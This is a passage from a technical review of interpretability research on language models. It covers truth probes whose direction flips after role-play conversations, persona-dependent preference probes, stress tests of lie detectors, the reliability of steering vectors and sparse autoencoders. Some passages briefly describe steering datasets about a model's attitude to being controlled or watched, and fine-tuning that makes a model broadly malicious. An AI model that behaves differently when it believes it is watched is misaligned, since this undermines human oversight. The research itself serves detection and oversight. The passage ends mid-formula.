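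In both, the margin stayed positive for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage of its answers that were correct.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
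| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The opposite day conversation reversed most answers to general questions, but the two longer conversations hardly affected them. After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every chakra question wrong.

Several variations help to identify the cause:

- **Gemma's own replies.** Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma respond. The flip was similar, so it doesn't depend on who wrote the text.
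- **Two sides of an argument.** In a scripted debate, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking.
- **A late correction.** They added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user revealed that it had been an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier answers. The margin recovered substantially but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.
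- **Stories.** A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did.

The flips were also fairly consistent across layers, starting at about layer 24, where the probe first became reliable. They were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4B version. This could be an effect of size itself, or the smallest model may be worse at using context. Qwen3 14B could not serve as a check on the longer conversations, because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even in an empty context.

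### Steering before and after the conversation

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether adding a direction has the same effect throughout a conversation. The first direction comes from a point where the model has already answered, so they found a new one by training a probe on the token just before the answer. They trained it to predict whether the correct answer was "yes", again using both empty and opposite-day contexts.

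Adding the new direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions in an empty context, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation.

The chakras result is direct evidence that the effect of adding a vector can reverse within one conversation. The vector may still have carried the same information throughout. In the earlier example of honest and lying prompts, a direction perfectly distinguished true statements from false ones in both settings, but later layers used it in opposite ways.

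The steering results also can't show what caused the flips in the margin, because the two experiments used different directions at different token positions. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not found the mechanism behind the flips. They tested few conversations and few concepts, and they can't rule out that asking the question itself changes the role the model is playing.

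### Three explanations of a flip

On the local view, **the direction changed its meaning**. The generic questions didn't flip, so the direction would have to mean different things for different topics at the same point in the conversation. This could happen if chakra questions now lie in a region with its own truth direction. A probe trained on those questions in that context should then find a different truth direction, and no single direction should work for both chakra and generic questions. Lampinen and colleagues did not train such a probe.

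**The direction may always have tracked what the current role would assert.** If so, the margin should follow the role, whoever wrote the text. It should swing during the debate, change little after a story, and stay positive for generic questions, since someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. All of this happened. Opposite day is harder to explain, because the refitted direction was trained to favour the factual answer even when the model was supposed to say the reverse. But a person playing that game still believes the facts, so the refitted direction could track what the role *sincerely* believes. Those beliefs match the facts throughout the training data and differ from them in the chakras conversation.

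One possible explanation is that **the direction kept its meaning and the model's assessment of the statements changed**. If so, the new assessment should persist through a change of role, and the model should defend the claims and reason from them. The debate is evidence against this explanation, since the assessment would have to reverse whenever the speaker changed. The late correction is ambiguous because one exchange undid much of the flip, as a change of role should, but part of it remained.

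Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a change in the model's beliefs as the explanation, and role-play fits their results best. Both explanations are compatible with a global direction. The flip therefore shows either that "factual" was the wrong label for the direction or that the model no longer assessed the claims correctly. It doesn't by itself show that the direction's meaning is local.

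### Evidence from other role-play experiments

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of a direction that follows the current role, also in Gemma 3 27B. A probe trained to predict which tasks the model preferred as its default assistant scored harmful tasks 4.52 below harmless ones on average. When a prompt made the model play an evil character, the same probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 above the harmless ones.

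This direction seems to represent what the current character favours, so someone who had labelled it "harmlessness" would think that its meaning had flipped. Its scores predicted the evil character's own choices, with a correlation of 0.24. The assistant's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with those choices, so the probe wasn't just measuring what the assistant would want. Gilg and colleagues then added the direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. Across six characters, varying the strength of this intervention from one extreme to the other raised the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to 95%. The direction also separated true from false statements by about 1.9 standard deviations under the default assistant, so a direction that looks like truth may partly reflect preference.

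#### Is the truth still readable?

If a probe flips only because it missed a shared truth direction, a better probe should still work during role-play. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using Gemma 3 27B and two other models. They collected 8,916 responses, some from the default assistant and others from the same models playing 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then put both the true and the false response after the same character prompt, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the prompt.

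Many of the eight existing probes failed, and all eight failed at least one of three further tests. The true answer was less likely than the false one in the first test, contradicted a character's private belief in the second, and broke a formatting instruction in the third. In the formatting test, for example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to prefer "(13)" to "[11]".

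They then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions. The probe passed all three tests and separated true from false responses during role-play. This is good evidence that a direction for the default assistant's view persists when the model plays a character who disagrees. A missed shared direction is therefore a plausible explanation of the flips Lampinen and colleagues found, but von Klinski and colleagues used short prompts rather than long conversations.

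#### Does role-play change the model's assessment?

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found no flip. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, such as Darwin, and scored false statements that those figures would have believed. These statements scored somewhat higher than falsehoods the figures would have rejected, but still closer to those falsehoods than to true statements.

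They also fine-tuned the model to play each figure. These models defended the outdated beliefs only 14% of the time when challenged. Fine-tuning on harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make a model broadly malicious. A model changed this way defended false claims related to its new behaviour 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. The scores of false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities also moved 28% of the way from the average for false claims to the average for true ones. A real change in assessment therefore seems to differ from ordinary role-play, at least when training produces it.

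It isn't clear why Lampinen and colleagues found a flip and Sturgeon and colleagues didn't. Sturgeon and colleagues put their statements in the user's turn, but scoring them in the model's turn gave similar results, so placement doesn't seem to explain the difference. A long conversation may establish a role more firmly than a prompt does. Running Sturgeon and colleagues' tests of defence and reasoning on the chakras conversation could distinguish role-play from a changed assessment.

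#### Comparing directions between roles

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* offers the most direct support for the idea that the direction itself changes. It reports that vectors for traits such as assertiveness differ when researchers extract them while the model plays different characters, and that these differences correspond to differences in steering and in how well probes work.

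However, extracting a new vector in each context can exaggerate the change. When Jayabahu retrained the ally-only probe under each of 14 system prompts, its AUROC on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1 under all 14. The differences between characters are therefore compatible with a joint direction that works for all of them.

### Premises that change a truth score

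A truth direction should give a statement a different score when the context provides relevant evidence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this with premises and hypotheses from school science. For example, the hypothesis that New York's shortest days are in December is supported by the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and has winter in December.

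A logistic regression probe trained on Llama 2 7B without any premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 by themselves, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. The probe's direction seems to keep its meaning while the model's assessment of the hypotheses changes.

But irrelevant text also changed the scores. Replacing the premises with random characters moved the probability about 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as much. Training with premises present reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. The probe's score can therefore change for reasons unrelated to evidence, so a change in score isn't enough to show a change in assessment.

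Schouten and colleagues obtained better evidence by intervening on Llama 2 13B. They moved the activations of affirmed premises towards the false end of the truth direction. This lowered the probabilities of hypotheses that the premises supported by up to about ten percentage points, and raised those of hypotheses that the premises contradicted. If later tokens had merely copied the change, both sets of probabilities should have moved the same way. The model seems to have used the premise's position along the direction to assess the hypothesis, so the direction has a similar role for both sentences.

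They also found that the later layers of an instruction-tuned version of another model, OLMo-7B, were more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. This might help explain why replaying someone else's conversation is enough to cause a flip.

### Structures learned from context

Context can also rearrange the representations of individual words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a square grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by moving at random between neighbours on the grid. Once the model had read enough of the list, the average activations for the words formed a similar grid when plotted along their two main directions of variation.

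When the context arranged the days of the week in a new order, the representations kept the usual weekly ring in the first two directions of variation and added a ring for the new order in the third and fourth.

The grid might seem to show that the model gives words new meanings, but *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. Some attention heads copy information from each token to the next. Since consecutive words are always neighbours on the grid, each word's average activation picks up a mixture of its neighbours. If word $i$ starts with a random vector $e_i$ and has neighbours $N(i)$, one round of mixing gives

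$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j.$$

This alone produced a grid from random vectors. In Llama, disabling the 32 heads that most strongly attend to the previous token disrupted the grid and reduced the probability given to valid next words from about 0.90 to 0.30. Disabling 32 random heads reduced it only to about 0.85.

In the formula, every $e_j$ is the same before and after the mixing, so the arrangement of the activations changes while each word's direction keeps its meaning. A large change in geometry is therefore compatible with global directions. The formula is a simplification, since real heads transform what they copy, and it doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) also reports that models often can't use such structures flexibly, which is another reason not to treat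 the grid as a new set of meanings.

### Consequences for sparse autoencoders

A standard SAE decomposes each activation without using the ones before it. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that the SAE training objective implicitly assumes that latents are independent from one token to the next, and that the number of latents needed per token stays roughly constant. Language model activations violate both assumptions. The activations of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one, and the number of dimensions that activations occupied grew as the text went on.

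Lubana and colleagues prove that if an SAE can use no more latents than the activations' local dimension and its reconstruction error is low, some nearby activations must have different sets of active latents. A latent can therefore switch off as a conversation develops even if the feature it represents is still present, much as "shovel" latents are lost when an adjective is added. This isn't evidence that the latent's direction has changed meaning.

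Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that it can predict from earlier tokens and a new part:

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}).$$

An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ from the context, and a sparse encoder computes the new code $z_{n,t}$ from what remains. In Gemma 2 2B, this method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. The predictable code recovered the word grid much more clearly, and in chats it separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. This suggests that information about who is speaking, which mattered so much in the debate about consciousness, is in the part that changes slowly.

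Lampinen and colleagues cite this work when they warn that SAE features may not keep their meanings throughout a conversation. Neither group tested whether an individual latent's meaning changes during a conversation. Temporal Feature Analysis drops the assumption that latents are independent over time, but it still gives each latent a fixed direction because it uses the same dictionary $D$ for both codes at every token.

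## Steering vectors that work only on some inputs

The chakras conversation, which reversed a steering vector's effect, was long and strange, but similar reversals occur between ordinary one-question prompts on the same topic. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure the effect of steering separately for each input. On several of their datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the inputs.

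Like a probe, a steering vector can fail on some inputs for several reasons. It may have different effects in different regions, the researchers may have estimated the wrong vector, or no single vector may work on all the inputs.

### Measuring steerability for each input

Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets, most of them about a chatbot's opinions, personality or attitude to being controlled. A typical prompt shows the model a statement, asks whether it would say such a thing, and offers "Yes" and "No" as options A and B in random order. They obtained each vector by contrastive activation addition (CAA), Panickssery and colleagues' method, as the average difference in activations between the answer that matches the behaviour and the one that doesn't. They added multiples $\lambda$ of the vector at layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-Chat or layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using seven values of $\lambda$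 from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded

$$m(\lambda) = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-),$$

the log-odds of the matching answer over the other one. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits these seven points. The seven multipliers add up to zero and their squares add up to 7, so the slope is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{7}\sum_{\lambda} \lambda\, m(\lambda).$$

A slope of 0.5 means that adding the vector once multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

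An average slope can hide anti-steerable inputs. If half the inputs in a dataset have a slope of 2 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 0.5 and the vector seems to work. The slopes of individual inputs formed a single cluster for willingness to accept a new, neutral goal, one of the more steerable behaviours, but two clusters for short-sightedness about rewards. In some datasets with two clusters, one cluster had negative slopes.

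### Answer letters

In some datasets, much of the variation depended on whether the matching answer was A or B, or on whether it was "Yes" or "No". A simple model shows how this could make half the inputs anti-steerable. Suppose adding the vector raises the log-odds of the matching answer by $b$ because of what the answer means, and also raises the log-odds of A over B by $k$ whatever the question is. The slope is then

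$$s = \begin{cases} b + k & \text{if A is the matching answer,} \\ b - k & \text{if B is.} \end{cases}$$

If $k$ is greater than $b$, every input whose matching answer is B is anti-steerable. The slopes form two clusters, one of them negative, even though the vector does exactly the same thing to every input. This failure comes from naming the vector after a behaviour when it mostly favours a letter, not from anything local.

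Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data, so the vector should not have encoded "A" or "B", but the bias remained. It favoured B for the neutral-goal dataset and A for one about the model's awareness of being a language model. Correcting for a model's general preference for A would not help, because that preference adds the same amount to $m(\lambda)$ at every $\lambda$ and so does not change the slope. In other datasets, the letter and the word together explained little of the variation, so something else must be responsible. The choice of layer is probably not the cause, since a new search on the worst datasets almost always picked the same layer as before.

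### Changed prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors work under prompts other than the ones they came from. For the dataset about being watched, for instance, they added "You believe you are being watched by humans" to the user's message or the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions. In some tests, they took a vector from the ordinary prompt and applied it where the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In others, they took a vector from a prompt whose system message encouraged the behaviour and applied it where the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

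Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt were mostly also easy to steer under the changed ones (the rank correlation across datasets was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). But steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, especially for Qwen, and a few datasets fell far below the trend. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly (the correlation between the gap in behaviour and the success of transfer was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is a problem in practice, because people usually want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

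Tan and colleagues present these tests as evidence about the linear representation hypothesis. They argue that a vector has to work in new settings to support a global direction, because success on familiar inputs shows only local linearity, which any smooth function has at a small enough scale. This is a good reason to prefer their tests to earlier ones. However, they changed only the instruction and kept questions from the same dataset, so the two sets of activations may not have been very far apart. The tests also concern writing a feature into the activations, and a vector can fail at that even if the feature can be read along a global direction.

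### Agreement among the training examples

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the training data that a vector would be unreliable, using 36 datasets of the same kind and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each training question $i$ gives one activation difference $\Delta_i$, and the steering vector $v$ is their average. Braun's first measure is directional agreement, the average cosine between $\Delta_i$ and $v$. The second is how well the two classes separate along $v$:

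$$d' = \frac{\lvert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm^2$ are the means and variances of the scores of the two classes. Datasets with higher agreement were easier to steer, and so were datasets with better separation. Here a dataset counts as reliable if steering lowers the log-odds of the matching answer on only a small share of test inputs.

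Both measures are useful warnings, because a researcher can compute them before steering anything. Braun goes further and concludes that steering fails because a single linear shift is too simple to approximate a nonlinear representation. Low agreement doesn't establish this. Compare two cases:

- Every difference is $v + n_i$, where $v$ is the same each time and the $n_i$ are unrelated vectors, perpendicular to $v$ and to each other and three times as long. These could come from whatever else differs between the two answers. The cosine between each difference and $v$ is $1/\sqrt{1 + 9} \approx 0.32$.
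- The questions fall into ten equal groups, and the behaviour has a different direction in each, perpendicular to the other nine. The cosine between each difference and the average is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$.

The first case has a perfectly global direction and the second has none, but the agreement is the same in both. The average cosine between pairs of differences is also about 0.1 in both. The spread of those cosines distinguishes the two cases. In the first, every pair has a cosine of 0.1, while in the second, pairs from the same group have a cosine of 1 and all other pairs have a cosine of 0.

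*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a concept's direction varies between questions. For each concept, the researchers applied five pairs of contrasting prompts to 100 questions. A concept has high "granularity" if the five activation differences agree within each question but their shared direction changes from one question to the next. For concepts with higher granularity, the best steering vector found by a search tended to score lower ($r = -0.46$), and the search tended to take longer ($r = 0.44$).

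This is better evidence for location-dependent steering than low agreement is, but granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the best score. The direction could also change between questions simply because an angry answer about cooking uses different words from an angry answer about tax. If these word differences add a vector $n_q$ that depends only on the question $q$, all five prompt pairs for that question will share it. Agreement will then be high within a question and low between questions, even if every difference vector also contains the same vector for anger.

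Braun compared vectors from seven types of training prompt and found that they pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. This is another reason not to read too much into angles. If later layers don't respond to a direction $n$, then $v$ and $v + n$ have the same effect, however large the angle between them.

### When a fixed vector is the right intervention

Even if a behaviour has a global direction, the best vector to add may depend on the starting point. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, argue that many steering methods implicitly try to increase a log density ratio,

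$$r(x) = \log \frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)},$$

where $p_+$ is the density of activations that go with the desired behaviour and $p_-$ the density of those that go with the undesired one. If the two classes are equally common, $r(x)$ is the log-odds that $x$ belongs to the desired class. Its gradient is therefore the best local direction for reading the behaviour, and a small step along it increases $r$ the fastest.

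Suppose each class is Gaussian, with mean $m_\pm$ and covariance $S_\pm$. Then

$$\log p_\pm(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x - m_\pm)^\top S_\pm^{-1}(x - m_\pm) + \text{constant},$$

and subtracting the two gradients gives

$$\nabla r(x) = S_-^{-1}(x - m_-) - S_+^{-1}(x - m_+).$$

If the covariances are equal, the terms in $x$ cancel and the gradient is $S^{-1}(m_+ - m_-)$ everywhere, so the same direction is best from every starting point. Linear discriminant analysis finds this direction, which matches the difference of means if the activations also vary equally in all directions. If the covariances differ, the gradient contains the term $(S_-^{-1} - S_+^{-1})x$, so it changes with $x$.

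For example, let the class means be $m_+ = (1, 1)$ and $m_- = (-1, -1)$. If both covariances are $\text{diag}(1, 4)$, the gradient is $(2, 0.5)$ everywhere, which is constant but differs from the difference of means, $(2, 2)$. Now let the desired class be more compact, with $S_+ = \text{diag}(1, 1)$ and $S_- = \text{diag}(1, 4)$. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla r(x) = (2,\; 1.25 - 0.75\,x_2),$$

and its second coordinate changes sign at $x_2 = 5/3$. The table follows two undesired activations, one at the class mean and one two standard deviations above it.

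| Start | Gradient | $r$ before steering | $r$ after adding $(2, 2)$ | $r$ after adding $(2, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, -1)$ | $(2, 2)$ | −3.31 | 3.19 | 0.69 |
| $(-1, 3)$ | $(2, -1)$ | −1.31 | −0.81 | 2.69 |

Adding the difference of means works very well from the first point, but from the second it overshoots and the activation still looks undesired. A method that adapted to the starting point could add $(2, -2)$ to the second point, which would raise $r$ to 3.19.

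But the fixed vector $(2, 0)$ also succeeds from both points. The first coordinate of the gradient is 2 everywhere, so adding $(2, 0)$ raises $r$ by exactly 4 from any starting point. This direction therefore has a constant meaning, even though the best intervention depends on the starting point. If an input-dependent method outperforms the difference of means, the reason may only be that the difference of means was a poor choice of fixed vector.

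The density ratio is also a limited guide to steering because it describes which class an activation resembles, and the rest of the network may respond differently. When the covariances are equal, $r$ keeps growing as the activation moves along the gradient, even past the activations that real text produces. The formula therefore gives a direction but not a strength, which researchers have to set another way.

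### Changing only the strength

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction $d$ fixed at each layer and let only its strength depend on the activation:

$$x' = x + (c \cdot x + b)\,d.$$

They learn the vector $c$ and the constant $b$ from ten examples of the desired output, without changing the model's weights. The strength can also be negative. In one demonstration, a single direction per layer made one field of a structured output more positive and another more negative.

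This is enough to fix the earlier example in which the activation was $(t, h)$ and the log-odds of answering "true" were $t \times h$. Adding $\varepsilon(1, 0)$ had opposite effects on honest and lying prompts, but adding $\varepsilon h(1, 0)$ changes the log-odds by $\varepsilon h^2 = \varepsilon$ in both. The method can do this by setting $c = (0, \varepsilon)$, so that the activation's component $h$ along one global direction scales the vector added along another.

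Hsu and colleagues tested 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, translation and avoiding repetition, without mentioning the task in the prompt. The fixed-strength baseline used the same directions, with one strength for all layers. They also tried random directions. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Direction | Strength | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
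|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Fixed | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Concept | Learned | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Random | Fixed | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| Random | Learned | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |

Learning the steering strength raised accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points when the direction came from a probe for the concept, and by 24 to 40 points when the direction was random. In Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with a learned strength beat the concept direction with a fixed one. A random direction has no particular meaning that could vary with context, so most of the gain for random directions must come from the learned strength.

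Rewriting the formula makes this less surprising:

$$x' = (I + d\,c^\top)\,x + b\,d.$$

The method applies one affine map per layer to all of activation space, without dividing it into regions, and its training is a small amount of fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, it learns 4,097 numbers per layer, whereas the baseline has a single number for the entire model. The method also gives each layer its own strength and lets that strength vary with the input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of either change.

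Hsu and colleagues tested a simpler, existing method that scales one overall strength by a probe's output at each layer. It was about as accurate as a fixed strength, so the more complex method's gain seems to depend on what it learns from the example outputs.

### Choosing a direction by region

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the steering direction with the input. It steers the outputs of selected attention heads. For each head, it sorts the activations for the desired and undesired behaviour into two to six clusters each, and pairs every undesired cluster with a desired one. The vector between the two centres of each pair is a candidate direction. When the model runs, the method uses either the direction from the cluster nearest the current activation or the direction best aligned with that activation. The next section, on region-based decompositions, covers the related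 idea of steering towards the centre of a region.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA with a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness. Across six models, steering with the best-aligned direction raised the score by an average of 34.2% over the unsteered model, and steering with the nearest cluster raised it by 28.5%. Two fixed-vector baselines gained less. Inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds one difference of means to each selected head, gained 16.2%, and CAA gained 10.8%.

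These averages depend heavily on Gemma 2 2B, which scored 0.279 without steering. Its score rose to 0.572 with the best-aligned direction (a relative gain of 105%) and to 0.463 with ITI. On Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, ITI did slightly better than the best-aligned direction.

Refusals also complicate the comparison, because a model that replies "I have no comment" says nothing false but isn't informative. Llama 2 7B refused 37% of the questions without steering, 31% with ITI and 8% with the best-aligned direction. The best-aligned direction may therefore have scored higher because the model answered more questions, not because truth has several local directions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two explanations are connected, because a fixed vector tends to push activations towards the easiest way of being truthful, which for a chatbot is often to refuse.

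One of their own ablations points towards a shared direction. They pair desired and undesired clusters so that the candidate directions are as similar to each other as possible. When they dropped this restriction and let each input combine its nearest desired and undesired clusters, the score fell on all six models compared with the ordinary nearest-cluster version, by 0.033 on average. If the right direction differed a lot between regions, forcing the directions to be similar should have lowered the score. Noisy cluster centres could also explain the result, since the restriction would smooth out some of the noise.

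Swapping directions between clusters would test the local explanation more directly. If the clusters have their own directions, using one cluster's direction on inputs from another should work much worse than using the matching direction. If it works equally well, the clusters were not needed.

### Computing a new direction for each activation

The method that Dalili and colleagues built on the density ratio has no fixed set of directions. It moves each activation towards nearby examples of the desired behaviour and away from nearby examples of the undesired one, recomputing the direction after every small step. It also keeps the activation's length constant. On TruthfulQA, it had the highest score of all the methods they compared, in all four models:

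| Model | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | New direction at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 32.8 | 37.9 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 47.3 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 53.6 | 61.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 69.7 |

The fixed CAA vector accounted for 59% to 89% of the total improvement, and the adaptive method added 2 to 7 points. Some of that gain may come from adjusting the steering strength, because the adaptive method steers less when an activation already resembles the desired class. In the earlier Gaussian example, stopping sooner would also have reduced the overshoot from $(-1, 3)$.

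Steering strength matters even more on unrelated tasks. Several methods that Dalili and colleagues fitted on TruthfulQA made models worse at school mathematics (GSM8K) and exam questions (MMLU). When they added a gate that weakens steering on prompts unlike the training data, accuracy with CAA on both tests returned to nearly its unsteered level in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector had not changed, so avoiding this damage doesn't require a different direction for mathematics, and the damage doesn't show that the truth direction means something else there. The gate also lowered the four gated methods' TruthfulQA scores by between 1.8 and 4.5 points.

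### Learned displacements

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) replaces the steering vector with small additions to the matrices that the attention blocks use, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses for many concepts. The additions stay fixed after training, but they shift activations differently on different inputs because attention mixes information from the whole context.

On AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards a given concept, the method beat a written prompt in all six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, it scored 1.55 out of 2, compared with 1.32 for the prompt. This shows that the learned method is effective, but not how much it gains from letting the displacement vary, because the table has no fixed vector trained on the same data.

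For each of 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues compared their average displacement with the CAA vector. The two were more similar for concepts that change the whole output, such as its language or format, than for concepts such as the framing of an argument. This suggests that a fixed vector might work less well for the second kind of concept. But as they point out, low similarity doesn't rule out that some other fixed direction could work, and Braun's results with seven prompt types show that very different vectors can steer equally well.

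### Following a curve

The text-to-image study *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* makes a fairer comparison because it fits straight and curved paths to the same data. For each concept, the researchers generated images at five stages, always from the same initial noise. For hair, for example, the stages were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. They then fitted either one direction or one curve to the activations.

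With the image generator FLUX.1-schnell, using the curve instead of the straight path raised the cosine between the change in the image and the intended change in its description from 0.108 to 0.170. It also lowered FID, which measures how far the images were from ones the model produces when prompted directly, from 47.9 to 28.6. Hair tended to switch abruptly from straight to curly along the straight path, but became wavy in between along the curve.

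The curve has many more parameters, since each of the 3,072 coordinates follows its own function. But overfitting probably doesn't explain its advantage, because the researchers tested on images from new random seeds. The curve also did better when they fitted both paths to the first three stages and steered towards the last two. For hair, its predicted displacements had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the real ones, compared with 0.20 for the straight path. The advantage was smaller for concepts whose stages lie nearly on a line. The curve still left 47% of the variation in displacements unexplained, while the best line left 62%.

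This is good evidence that the right vector for some concepts depends on the starting point. Under the gradient definition, curliness has no single direction, because the vector changes with how curly the hair already is. But the method uses the same curve for every person, so the result supports a curved representation of a concept more than the idea that its meaning depends on the surrounding context. Concepts that vary smoothly in images may also be a poor guide to concepts like honesty or refusal.

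### Where fixed vectors do well

Fixed vectors work well for many behaviours. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, a fixed strength was about as good as a learned one for making film reviews more positive (86% vs 87.5%) and for refusing toxic requests (95% vs 94.5%), and better for making the style more pompous (82% vs 77%). Learning the strength helped most with tasks such as avoiding repetition, reasoning step by step and translating, where it raised accuracy by 22 to 35 points. These tasks require different things at different points in the output, so a fixed strength suits them poorly even if the direction always means the same thing.

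Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful fixed vector often exists but takes effort to find. The best layer and strength differ between concepts, so a study that uses the same settings for all of them will make some concepts look impossible to steer. They found that steering tends to work well at layers where the activation differences agree most at the end of the prompt. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by about 40%.

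This fits less well with Tan and colleagues' finding that one layer was best for almost all of their datasets. But Robertson and colleagues judged free-form text, while Tan and colleagues used multiple-choice answers. A vector's best score can also be good even if the vector has the opposite effect on some inputs, because the score is an average.

The choice of questions can also matter. It probably did when Ying and colleagues found that domain-specific truth directions steered factual answers better than a general one.

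### Testing whether any fixed vector works

To show that a behaviour needs local steering, a researcher has to rule out every fixed vector at that layer, and not just the difference of means. For small steps, adding $v$ to input $i$ changes the log-odds of the desired answer by $g_i \cdot v$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at that input. If the gradients of $n$ inputs are linearly independent, the equations

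$$g_i \cdot v = 1, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

always have a solution. Llama-2-7b-Chat has 4,096 dimensions, and each of Tan and colleagues' main datasets had about 400 training questions. So there is very probably some vector that would push all 400 the right way, including those that the CAA vector pushed the wrong way.

Such a vector might only fit the quirks of those questions, so it should be tested on new ones. A researcher could adapt the earlier comparison of joint and separate probes by sorting the inputs into groups, for example by the sign of their response to the CAA vector, and comparing one vector trained on all the groups with a separate vector for each. The letters and words of the answers should be balanced within every group, and each vector should be used at its own best strength. If only the separate vectors work on new inputs, despite plenty of data, then probably no fixed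 vector is enough at that layer, though the *reading* direction could still be global.

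## One dictionary of directions compared with a set of local regions

Most of the evidence so far concerns one direction at a time. Researchers can also fit a global model and a local model to all of a layer's activations and compare the results. The usual global model is a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds every activation from the same dictionary of directions. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) compared it with a local model that has a separate centre and set of directions for each region of activation space.

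### How a mixture of factor analysers works

A factor analyser explains why many numbers vary together by assuming that a few hidden factors drive them. A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) contains one for each region. In region $k$, the model of an activation is

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are the directions in which its activations mainly vary, $z$ gives the position along each of them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, independent in each coordinate. Both $z$ and $\varepsilon$ are Gaussian, so each region is an elongated cloud with covariance $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$, where $\Psi$ contains the noise variances.

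To assign an activation to a region, the method computes each region's responsibility for it,

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)},$$

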